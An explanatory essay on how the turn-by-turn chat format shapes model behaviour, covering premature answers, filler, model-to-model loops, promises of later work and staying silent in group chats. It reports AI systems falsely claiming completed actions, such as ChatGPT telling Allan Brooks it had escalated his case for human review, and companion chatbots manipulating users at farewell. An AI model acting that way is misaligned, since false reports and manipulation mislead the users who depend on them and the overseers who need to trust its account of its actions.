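Software could decide when a model should ask for more information if a signal inside the model showed that some was missing. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for such a signal using 423 conversations that reveal a task one fact at a time. They took 1,661 "turn-states" from these, each consisting of the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and labeled whether the task was answerable at that point.

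They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the labels. Given a random pair of turn-states from the same point in a conversation, one incomplete and one complete, the probe ranked the incomplete one higher about 80% of the time (chance is 50%). A classifier given only the words in the user's messages managed 79%. The models' internal states do contain the information, but the probe extracted nothing from them that wasn't already in the text. Probes trained on single questions did worse, classifying the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

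Kamiński and colleagues nevertheless tried having the software prompt the model to ask one clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that something was missing. A simulated user answered with a fact it had not yet revealed, or said that it had no further details. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct result for four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

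| When the model asked | Qwen3.5 | Granite | Gemma 4 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt told it to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Probe decided | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| True labels decided | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random moments | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| No questions, but user's messages repeated at the end | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

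Without special instructions, the models answered prematurely in 92% to 99% of conversations. The probe cut this to between 23% and 69%, but it clearly improved the results of only two models and made Qwen3.5's worse. Even a gate with perfect information about when facts were missing did little better. Repeating the user's messages before the final answer matched or beat the probe on every model, and it takes no effort from the user if the software does it. Laban and Hayashi recommend a manual version, in which users ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and then take the result to a new conversation.

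Preventing premature answers helped so little partly because many of them didn't make the final answer wrong. With the probe in place, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, within 4 percentage points for every model. In one conversation, a user had baked 6 trays of 12 muffins to sell at $2 each. The model prematurely calculated $144, then corrected the total to $108 after the user mentioned giving away a quarter of the muffins.

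This is hard to reconcile with the much lower scores that Laban and Hayashi found after early answers. The newer conversations had only three to five user messages, so errors had less time to build up, and the cases that passed the probe may have been mainly the easier ones. A premature answer probably does more harm when the model has to undo more of it.

The questions also made more work for the user, who wrote about five messages per conversation with the probe instead of about four. In 62% to 77% of conversations, the model asked at least one question that the remaining facts couldn't answer. The timing of the questions mattered even more, because asking just as often at random moments gave worse results than no special instruction. The simulated user never lost patience, but a person who has to answer three questions before getting any help may give up.

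*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes an early answer as a reasonable response to an incomplete request. The model infers what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer, instead of refusing repeatedly or asking endless questions. The paper argues that this fails when a particular user wanted something else, and that rewriting the user's input to make the intent clearer recovers much of the lost performance.

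That is a good reason to give a provisional answer that states its assumptions. A model could reply, "About an hour if he makes one a minute. How fast is he really?" An impatient user gets an estimate, and the question makes clear that it isn't final. The 70-minute answer was misleading because the model didn't state its guesses about the speed and the break.

### Is the turn structure or the training to blame?

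The turn structure lets the model answer too soon, spreads the facts over several messages and keeps early replies in the conversation. But multiple turns alone don't necessarily lower performance. GPT-4o translated a document about as well when it received two sentences at a time as when it received the whole document, because new sentences rarely changed the translation of earlier ones. Turns can even help. In the logic problems, models often gathered more of the necessary facts by asking questions over several turns than by asking the same number at once, presumably because each answer could guide the next question.

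Training may explain why models answer in an early turn instead of asking a question. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that standard training rewards the immediate reply rather than the outcome of the whole conversation. A clarifying question rates poorly by that standard, and most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for one.

Chen and colleagues kept the turn-by-turn format but changed the training of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on maths problems split over several messages, with example replies that put off answering or asked for a missing fact until the problem was complete. This made the models too unlikely to answer. They then ran two copies of each model. One received all the facts in a single message, while the other received them over several messages and wrote its own replies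 in between. Training adjusted the second copy so that its probabilities for each token of the final answer moved closer to those of the first. This didn't require a stronger model to imitate, because the model could already solve the problem when given all the facts at once.

Before this training, the models scored at least 31% lower on split maths problems than when they received the same facts in one message. Afterwards, they reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. The turn format therefore doesn't prevent a model from waiting for the facts and using them well. However, as with Ossama's fine-tuning of Gemma, the improvement doesn't show what caused the problem, and the training may have overcome one that came from the format. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested on problems split by the same procedure, in which the missing facts always arrived eventually, whereas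 real users may never send them.

An experiment that separates the effect of training from the effect of having to reply would have to vary both. Researchers could start from one base model and train two chat versions on the same tasks. The first would always get the whole task in one message. The second would get it in pieces, with a reward only for the final result. Researchers would then test both versions on split tasks, once requiring a reply to every message and once letting the model output a short "waiting" signal that the user never sees.

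If the first version stops answering early once it can wait, the required reply is the main cause. If it still answers early, but the second version doesn't even when it must write something, training is the main cause. The prompt would need to explain the signal for waiting clearly, because a model may ignore it simply because it has never seen one.

An easier test would need no training. The software could hold the user's messages until the user presses a "done" button, then send them to the model all at once, still as separate messages. If the model still did worse than with everything in one message, having to reply too soon couldn't be the cause.

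## What do models write when there is nothing to add?

Suppose a model has helped someone restart a garden pump, and the user writes, "It's running again." The user needs nothing more, but the software runs the model anyway. A typical reply might be, "So the pump is running again, well done for sticking with it! You cleaned the filter and reset the breaker, which often does the trick, although every system is different. Let me know if you need anything else!"

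This reply contains five common kinds of filler: a restatement of the user's message, praise for the user, a summary of what they just did, hedging, and an offer of more help. Such offers appear even in casual chat. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of small talk with robots, quotes a reply that invited the user to ask about "anything else I can help you with". The replies in that study also grew wordier and less coherent as the conversations went on.

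A reply of "Good to hear" would have been enough, so the requirement to reply explains very little of the pump message. The rest could come from training that rewards length, from uncertainty, or from a company's interest in keeping people chatting.

### Does training reward length?

A reward model is trained on judges' choices between replies. If the judges pick the longer reply slightly more often, a chat model can raise its score by writing more.

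Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from this training came from length alone. They took small Llama models already trained on example replies and trained them further with reward models. On general questions, the average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared replies of similar length from before and after the training, only 2% of the gain in score remained, so nearly all of it had come from writing more. The share that remained was 27% for multi-turn conversations and 53% for technical questions.

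They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on the reply's length. For a reply of *n* tokens and a target length *L*, the score was 1 − |*n*/*L* − 1|, which is highest when the reply is exactly the target length. On general questions, language models acting as judges chose the resulting model over the starting one in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for training with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one point better than the reward model.

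Even if the judges liked long replies, that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight replies from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the formula won 56% with replies of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the model toward fuller descriptions. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful.

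The preference data favored longer replies only slightly, but the reward models exaggerated this. On general questions, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model then picked the preferred reply only 52.6% of the time. This is barely better than chance, so the model had apparently learned little apart from length.

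These were small models from 2023, so the percentages don't show how much length matters in training today. More recent evidence suggests that some filler appears before preference training starts. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from early 2026, describes conversations between two copies of the same model. Some of these conversations used versions of the open Olmo models saved at different stages of training. An early version, which had learned only from example replies, listed ways it could help, then added a chain of postscripts, each repeating that it was there for the user. In conversations between later versions from that stage, the two copies sent the same polite paragraphs back and forth word for word.

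After preference training, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. The training seems to have reduced the empty phrases, although the post covers only five conversations per copy.

### Do models write more when they are unsure?

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose replies to 29% of the questions on average. (The abstract gives 50.4%, but that was its rate on just one of the five datasets.)

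Zhang and colleagues call this "verbosity compensation" and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. Their examples include:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's reply | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species | Repeats the question |
| What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large | Stays vague |
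| What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit | Lists several answers |
| Which NFL player has the quickest 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | Adds a detail |

Verbose replies were usually less accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by how many of the correct answer's words it contained, a measure that should favor long replies. Concise replies still scored 12 points higher on average. On questions about research papers, GPT-4o scored 70 when it was concise and 44 when it was verbose.

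They also measured uncertainty in four of the models, and in all four it rose with the length of the reply. The first-token probabilities suggest why. When a model is confident, the first token of the answer is clearly the most probable, but when it is uncertain, the probability is spread over many tokens and the model may begin with a safe word that carries no information, such as one from the question. After an opening like "The size of", the model has to keep writing to finish the sentence.

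This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Hard questions could make a model both uncertain and wordy without one causing the other. The pattern also has exceptions. On one dataset, Claude 3 Haiku's verbose replies scored 9 points higher than its concise ones. Length can still be a useful warning sign. When Zhang and colleagues passed Mistral 7B's verbose replies to GPT-4o for a second attempt, only 16% of the final replies were verbose, a smaller share than either model produced alone.

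Later findings point to other causes of long replies. Laban and Hayashi found "answer bloat" that came from leftovers of earlier attempts. In the 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 with nearly empty messages, reply length depended heavily on which punctuation marks the message contained. Three asterisks contain no more information about what a user wants than two hash signs do, so uncertainty about the request can't explain the difference.

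Uncertainty may explain vague answers and lists of guesses, but it doesn't explain the pump reply well. The user had just reported that the pump worked, so the model had no question to be unsure about.

### What happens when two models can't leave?

Researchers can remove the human by connecting two chat models so that each receives the other's messages as if a user had written them. Each model must reply to every message, and neither can end the conversation. Because there is no customer to keep chatting, commercial motives can affect the replies only through the models' earlier training.

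Anthropic ran 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long, for the system card of Claude Opus 4, a report it published with the model in May 2025. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations ended in spiritual language, emoji or near-silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to drift into.

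Some of the last messages were only a stage direction, such as "[Perfect stillness]". A model that writes this is describing silence, but the software still receives a message and passes it on.

When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. This shows that much of the late material existed only because the software kept running the models after they would have stopped. It doesn't show that the option to leave changed their style, since seven turns leave little time to reach that phase.

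The model can also drift into the same state when the prompt isn't open-ended. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave it a task or role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations.

#### The same format, different filler

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the "bliss" state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. All seven had to keep replying, so the format can't explain why only some of them ended up in that state.

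The most common topic also differs between models from the same company. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, lists it as consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%).

Farewells can also turn into loops. The post on attractor states describes 30-turn conversations started from five opening prompts. Goodbyes took up 30% to 50% of the turns for one model, and another repeated phrases such as "Until then" for roughly its last 12 turns. Two copies of an Olmo model kept wishing each other peaceful tides and guiding stars, with slightly different wording each time.

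In a conversation about climbing, two copies of GPT-5.2 polished a remark about how gyms grade their routes, then got stuck sending "Grades are local" back and forth. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* tried the same setup with GPT-4o. One copy wrote a six-step plan for involving parents and teachers in decisions about AI, and the other repeated it with minor additions. Both ended by offering to cover more, although neither was talking to anyone who needed the plan.

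In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye and then exchanged four blank messages. The blank messages didn't end the conversation, because the software kept prompting the copies for more turns. One copy then wrote that "continuing to exchange silence is just the recursive loop", and both said goodbye again.

The blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* calls the goodbye loop the most universal of these patterns, which seems too strong given what GPT-5.2 did. The post also argues that the need to produce output and the habits that determine the output are separate causes, and this is more convincing.

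Repetition can arise with very little prompting. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models continued each other's text from a seed sentence, up to 50 tokens at a time and without system instructions. Many of the conversations became repetitive, and each model's repetition then made the other more likely to repeat.

A slight habit of praise can grow in a similar way if each compliment prompts another. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Models became more flattering when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated themselves.

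Developers who generate conversations between models sometimes add a separate program to decide when to stop. The one in *SPASM* (2026) checks the last few messages for signs of closure, such as "that's all". In ordinary chat, the person ends the conversation by leaving, so users rarely see a loop that lasts 12 turns. They may still see the first message of one, such as an elaborate reply to "bye".

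### Who benefits from a long goodbye?

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people keep using them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps responded to a farewell. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in all. (The abstract speaks of "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.)

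A reply counted as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel they were leaving too soon, hinted that they would miss something, or pretended to hold them back.

| App | Manipulative replies (%) |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59 |
| Talkie | 57 |
| Replika | 31 |
| Character.ai | 26.5 |
| Chai | 13.5 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, it is 31%.

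The turn-by-turn format requires a model to reply to "goodbye", but not with a manipulative line such as "You're leaving already?" Flourish, a wellness app, replied to all 200 farewells without manipulation. It is made by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons.

This fits a commercial explanation but doesn't prove one. The apps probably differ in their models and instructions, and Character.ai offers millions of characters created by users, some of whom may have wanted a clingy companion. How an app earns money also doesn't neatly predict its rate. Chai showed ads and Replika didn't, yet Replika's rate was more than twice as high.

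De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether such replies keep people chatting, in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The chatbot answered with one of six scripted replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

After a plain goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The four other manipulative replies drew averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. The paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by "up to 14×" evidently refers to messages, since people's time in the chat rose only about sixfold.

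Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "before you go" line, and anger helped explain why people answered the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. When the chatbot pretended to grab one person's arm, the person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

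Like the model, these users were under pressure to reply, but they could close the window. In the last experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so a company that gains extra messages this way may lose customers later.

General-purpose assistants can also write far more than a farewell needs. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a joke in which people tell ChatGPT that they are about to delete the app. It responds with long farewells built from what it remembers of their chats. One ended, "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." A short reply such as "Goodbye, and good luck" would have satisfied the format. People share the most striking replies, so the trend doesn't show how common they are, or whether OpenAI wanted them.

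### When is apparent filler useful?

Some sentences that look like filler give the user information. If someone writes "I'll send the file tomorrow", the reply "Okay" confirms that the message arrived.

Restating a request can show whether the model has interpreted it correctly. If a tenant asks for help with a letter about a broken heater, "So you want a repair, not a rent reduction?" lets them correct a mistake before the model writes a page. Repeating "You want help with a letter about a heater" doesn't, because it leaves out what the tenant wants from the landlord, which is the uncertain part.

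Praise can soften a correction and make it more precise, as in "Your formula is right except for the last row," which lets the user know to keep most of the formula. When a reply opens with "Great formula!" and then replaces the whole formula, the praise doesn't help the user see what was wrong.

Even a reply with no information can help someone finish a conversation. The plain farewell in the companion experiment was "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day". Most people who received it left without writing more.

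## Can a model put off its answer until later?

When a person says "I'll get back to you," they are making a promise that others plan around, and it is often the best reply they can give. A chat model can write the same words, but ordinary chat software won't run the model again until the user sends another message, so a user who waits for the promised answer won't get one.

TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes a journalist's attempt to get a spreadsheet from ChatGPT in January 2026. He had nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries on early British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT offered to turn them into a spreadsheet and said its next message would contain the download link. After an hour he asked how much longer it would take, and it estimated two to three hours. The next day there was still no spreadsheet. ChatGPT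 then admitted that it couldn't work after a turn had ended, but it also claimed that his question about the timing had "paused the build", although it had never started one.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) uses the term "empty commitment" for a promise of later action that nothing in the software can carry out. A model may promise to send a reminder tomorrow, though it won't be running then; to email a summary, though it has no email tool; or to have a colleague call, though it can't contact one. A related problem is the false action claim, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists.

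Unlike an invented birthday, which is wrong in any app, "I'll remind you at nine" can be true or false depending on whether the app has a reminder tool and whether the model has just used it.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

In May 2025, ChatGPT led a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analyzed Brooks's transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Adler describes what happened after Brooks realized that ChatGPT had misled him for nearly a month.

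Brooks told ChatGPT that the conversation needed to be reported to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he questioned this, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that ChatGPT had manually triggered another. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

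ChatGPT had no way to request a human review, and it couldn't see whether any automatic flag existed. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler.

This is a particularly harmful form of false closure. Brooks's message called for an action, but the model only produced a sentence describing one. In ordinary software, pressing a "report" button sends the report, and a confirmation appears because the report went out. ChatGPT produced the confirmation without sending a report, and the two cases look the same on the screen. Asking again didn't help, because each question only led to more text from a model that had no record of reports to check.

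The format allowed an honest reply, such as "I can't report this, but you can write to OpenAI's support team." Brooks, however, couldn't tell from the chat that he needed to contact the team. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

### How often do models promise work they can't do?

Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They sent these to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and no information about when the software would run them. In 45.9% of the replies, the model made an empty promise or claimed to have done something it hadn't. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, did this in only 4.4% of its replies and usually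 said plainly that it couldn't help later.

These rates are probably somewhat too high for the open models. GPT-6.1 Sol also labeled the replies, including its own, and it flagged more failures than human annotators did. Even if every disputed flag were a mistake, the 45.9% rate would still be at least 31.5%. About half of the requests came from templates written for the test, and these requests led to more failures than those taken from real voice commands.

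Still, none of the five models could act later, so training probably explains most of the difference between them, as it does with guessing.

In everyday chat, such promises are much rarer, mainly because people seldom ask a chatbot to do something later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often ChatGPT falsely claimed to be working in the background. The rate was 16.0 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. At the lower rate, a billion turns would still contain 83,000 such claims. The sample excluded conversations with file attachments, so it would have missed the journalist's conversation with the nine photos.

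False claims of finished work were about 30 times as common. In 259 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 produced a false claim that it had completed a task or answered a question, almost the same rate as GPT-5.2.

Even a rare false promise can harm someone who depends on it. In the forum thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a user with memory problems describes relying on ChatGPT to keep track of work. This user might not notice for weeks that something ChatGPT promised never arrived.

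### How OpenAI discourages empty promises

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies false claims of background work as a form of deception, and the company has tried to train its models out of related habits. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When OpenAI tested both models with a broken web browser, o3 gave deceptive replies 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. The models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole drop.

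Instructions are another approach. *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, an unofficial copy of the instructions ChatGPT received in March 2026, prohibits the model from telling users to "sit tight" or estimating how long future work will take. It requires the model to do the task in its current reply and be honest about anything it couldn't finish.

The same instructions forbid clarifying questions when a task is hard or time is running out, and call partial completion "MUCH better". Following them would have spared the journalist a day of waiting. But they could also encourage premature answers, because a model that isn't allowed to wait or ask has to work with what the user has already said.

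### What if the model has a scheduler?

In another version of their test, Tang and colleagues gave the models a tool for scheduling tasks. The software would run the model again when a task came due, so the model could keep a promise to remind the user. The failure rate of the four open models fell to 14.8%. But for 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool, the model never called it.

They also tried three ways of preventing false promises. The first stated facts in the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second added rules, including one against promising anything the model had not scheduled. In the third, a program checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite it if it contained a false promise or claim. The table shows the changes in percentage points. A wrongful refusal means the model declined a request it could have carried out.

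| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts helped only when the model had no tools, since knowing that it can't act between messages doesn't prompt it to use a scheduler. Rewriting looks best in the table, but it only corrects the wording. If the model forgot to set a reminder, rewriting makes the reply honest but doesn't set the reminder.

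### Jobs that continue after the reply

Some software keeps a model running after the user has stopped waiting. OpenAI's *Background mode* explains how a developer's program can start a long task and get back a status instead of an answer. The program then checks the status every couple of seconds until it is no longer "queued" or "in_progress". A promise to answer later can be kept in this setup because the program keeps track of the job, regardless of what the model writes about it.

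The user also needs to know when the job is done. Microsoft's *Background Chat* describes a chat app that keeps working on a long request after the user leaves the page and can send a notification when the reply is ready.

A model may write as if it can keep working after its turn ends, even in software that doesn't allow this. In August 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor posted a bug report titled *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*. It described GPT-5 saying that it had started a big task and would report back, after which the thread would end. The user suspected that the model was trying to use a feature from a different app. If so, the promise would have been reasonable in that app but was false in Cursor.

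Even when a job runs in the background, its result doesn't reach the model automatically. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026) points out that in a typical system, the result is added to the model's text history as a later event. Something must still run the model on that longer text before it can tell the user about the result.

### Handing the problem to a person

A model can also defer by passing the problem to someone who can solve it. When Tang and colleagues told the models to act as customer support for a utility company, 27.3% of their promises of later action were on behalf of staff ("A colleague will call you back today"). With the generic assistant prompt, the share was 1.3%. The models couldn't contact anyone under either prompt. Once they could create support tickets, they stopped making promises about staff that the software couldn't pass on.

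In that test, the researchers assumed that a human team would act on every ticket. Brooks's experience shows why that assumption matters, since transferring a case to a person is of little use if nobody with the authority to act reads it. After ChatGPT's false reports, he wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and offered the full transcripts. According to Adler, the reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he asked for escalation to the safety or legal team, he received a generic message about hallucination.

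### Talking while another model works

On a phone call, a person can say "let me look that up" and keep chatting while searching. In two voice systems from 2026, a fast model similarly keeps talking while a slower one works on harder questions.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* introduced a system in May 2026 that pairs a fast model with a background model. The fast model handles the conversation in 200-millisecond slices. When a question needs longer thought or a web search, it sends the background model a request along with the full conversation so far. The fast model can answer follow-up questions and take in new details while the background model works. The background model returns its results piece by piece, and the fast model adds them to the conversation at a suitable moment.

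Adding the background model raised the fast model's score on a test of spoken reasoning questions from 75.7% to 96.5%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only selected partners could use the system at launch.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026, delegates to its text model GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe the process:

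1. When a voice conversation starts, the software opens a session with GPT-5.5 and has it process the initial context, before anyone has asked a hard question.
2. When the voice model needs help, it sends a request to that session on a separate path from the audio.
3. GPT-5.5 reasons or uses tools while the voice model continues the conversation. A slow search delays its own result but can't interrupt the sound.
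4. The result returns to the voice model, which works it into what it says.

This is real deferral, because "let me check" refers to work that another model is doing. But it works better for waits of seconds than hours. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so they adjusted how much GPT-5.5 reasons and how long its output can be, which may make some answers less thorough. The GPT-5.5 session also ends when the voice conversation does, so it can't deliver a reminder the next morning.

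A timer falls between these cases because the wait is short, but there may be nobody talking when it ends. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* describes asking ChatGPT's voice mode for a ten-minute baking timer. ChatGPT replied that it had started one and would speak up when it ended, although it couldn't keep time. Thinking Machines built a test for this ability, which includes requests such as a reminder to breathe every four seconds.

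### Is hidden reasoning a kind of deferral?

The hidden reasoning before many replies can last several minutes. This gives a model time to check a calculation, drop a bad first guess or, if it can use tools while reasoning, look things up. But the user is still waiting, and the turn still ends in a reply.

More thinking doesn't help if the missing information doesn't exist yet. If the courier publishes delivery times at six, the shop assistant can't work them out by reasoning at four. It would need to stop and run again after six.

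Hidden reasoning doesn't remove the pressure to produce an answer either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it replies, was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". The model could have detected the missing image while reasoning, but it still gave a number.

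### What a promise to return requires

Even if software can run a model again later, the model may still act at the wrong time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, a model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any of its postponed tasks was due. These tasks included taking asthma medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment when a slot opened. The software ran the model at every step, so the model always had the chance to act.

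They scored the models with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of actions the model took when they were due, *FP* the number it took when they were not, and *FN* the number of due actions it missed. A model that takes every action at every step therefore scores badly, as does one that never acts. The best result was 65.1%.

Frequent reminders to check for news didn't solve the problem. With a reminder every 30 simulated minutes, the score was 57.8%, because the models also acted more often when nothing was due. On tasks that depended on information the model had to look up, such as a new email, even the best setup completed only 15.8%. The models tested included GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better.

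*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates remembering an intention from recognizing when to act on it. A system must do both, and also drop any task the user has canceled or already done.

Deferring an answer has drawbacks even when it works. The user has to wait, and may have already made the decision by the time the answer comes. The model can also lose context. In Tang and colleagues' scheduler, a later run starts from a saved instruction, with no memory of past conversations. If the instruction reads only "check the order", the model may be unable to identify which order the customer meant.

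To make a promise that the customer waiting for a parcel could trust, the model would first call the scheduling tool to save the order number, the question and a time just after six. It would write "I'll check at six" only once the tool had confirmed the task. When the software ran the model again, the model would look up the delivery time and notify the customer. If the courier's site was down, it would need to tell the customer that too, so they didn't keep waiting for an update.

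The app could also list pending tasks beside the chat, with a button to cancel each one. The list would come from the scheduler, not the model, so a task the model promised but never scheduled would not appear. A similar list of submitted reports would have let Brooks see within seconds that ChatGPT had sent nothing to OpenAI.

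## Can a model learn to stay quiet in a group chat?

In a one-to-one chat, an unnecessary reply wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Now suppose four friends are planning a weekend trip in a group chat that includes an assistant. One asks another whether she can drive, she says yes, and a third posts a photo of the car. None of these messages is for the assistant. If it answered every one, it would write half the messages in the chat, and the friends would soon remove it.

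Sacks and colleagues described turn-taking rules in which only the person the speaker picks must reply. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) points out that with two people it is always clear who that is, but in a group several people might take the next turn. An assistant in a group must therefore decide after each message whether to speak, and it should usually stay quiet.

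Software can avoid having the model decide whether to reply by running it only when someone mentions it by name. That prevents most unwanted replies, but it also prevents the assistant from pointing out problems nobody would think to ask about, such as that the museum the friends have just chosen is closed on Saturdays.

### A token that means silence

In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to output a silence token, the character ">", when it has nothing to contribute. The software shows nothing when the model produces this token.

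Llama 3 8B wrote the training conversations because no suitable ones were available. For each of many questions from Yahoo Answers, it invented a setting and picked one of five reasons for an assistant to step in, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. It then wrote a discussion among two to six people in which an assistant called Nexus speaks exactly once.

In one of these discussions, John asks why the American emergency number is 911. Emily credits AT&T's operators, Mike has heard that the number comes from the Titanic, and Sarah agrees with Mike. Nexus then explains that the number was easy to remember and dial. When the model trains on this discussion, the correct output after John's, Emily's and Mike's messages is ">", and after Sarah's it is everything Nexus writes. Training minimizes the loss

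*L* = −(1/Σ*m*ᵢ) Σ *m*ᵢ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where *t*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the discussion, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for silence tokens and Nexus's words and 0 for everything else. The model therefore gets no practice at writing John's or Sarah's lines. It does get practice at staying quiet, which ordinary chat training rarely provides.

In use, the software has the model produce one token after each new message. If the token is ">", the software waits for the next message. Any other token starts a contribution, and the model continues until it produces the token that ends its text. The model still has to output something after every message, but people don't see that output when the model stays quiet.

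The example also shows a weakness of invented data. Mike is the one who brings up the Titanic, yet the correct output after his message is silence, only because Llama's script has Nexus speak one message later. A model that corrected Mike immediately would count as wrong. (Nexus never actually denies the Titanic story, either.)

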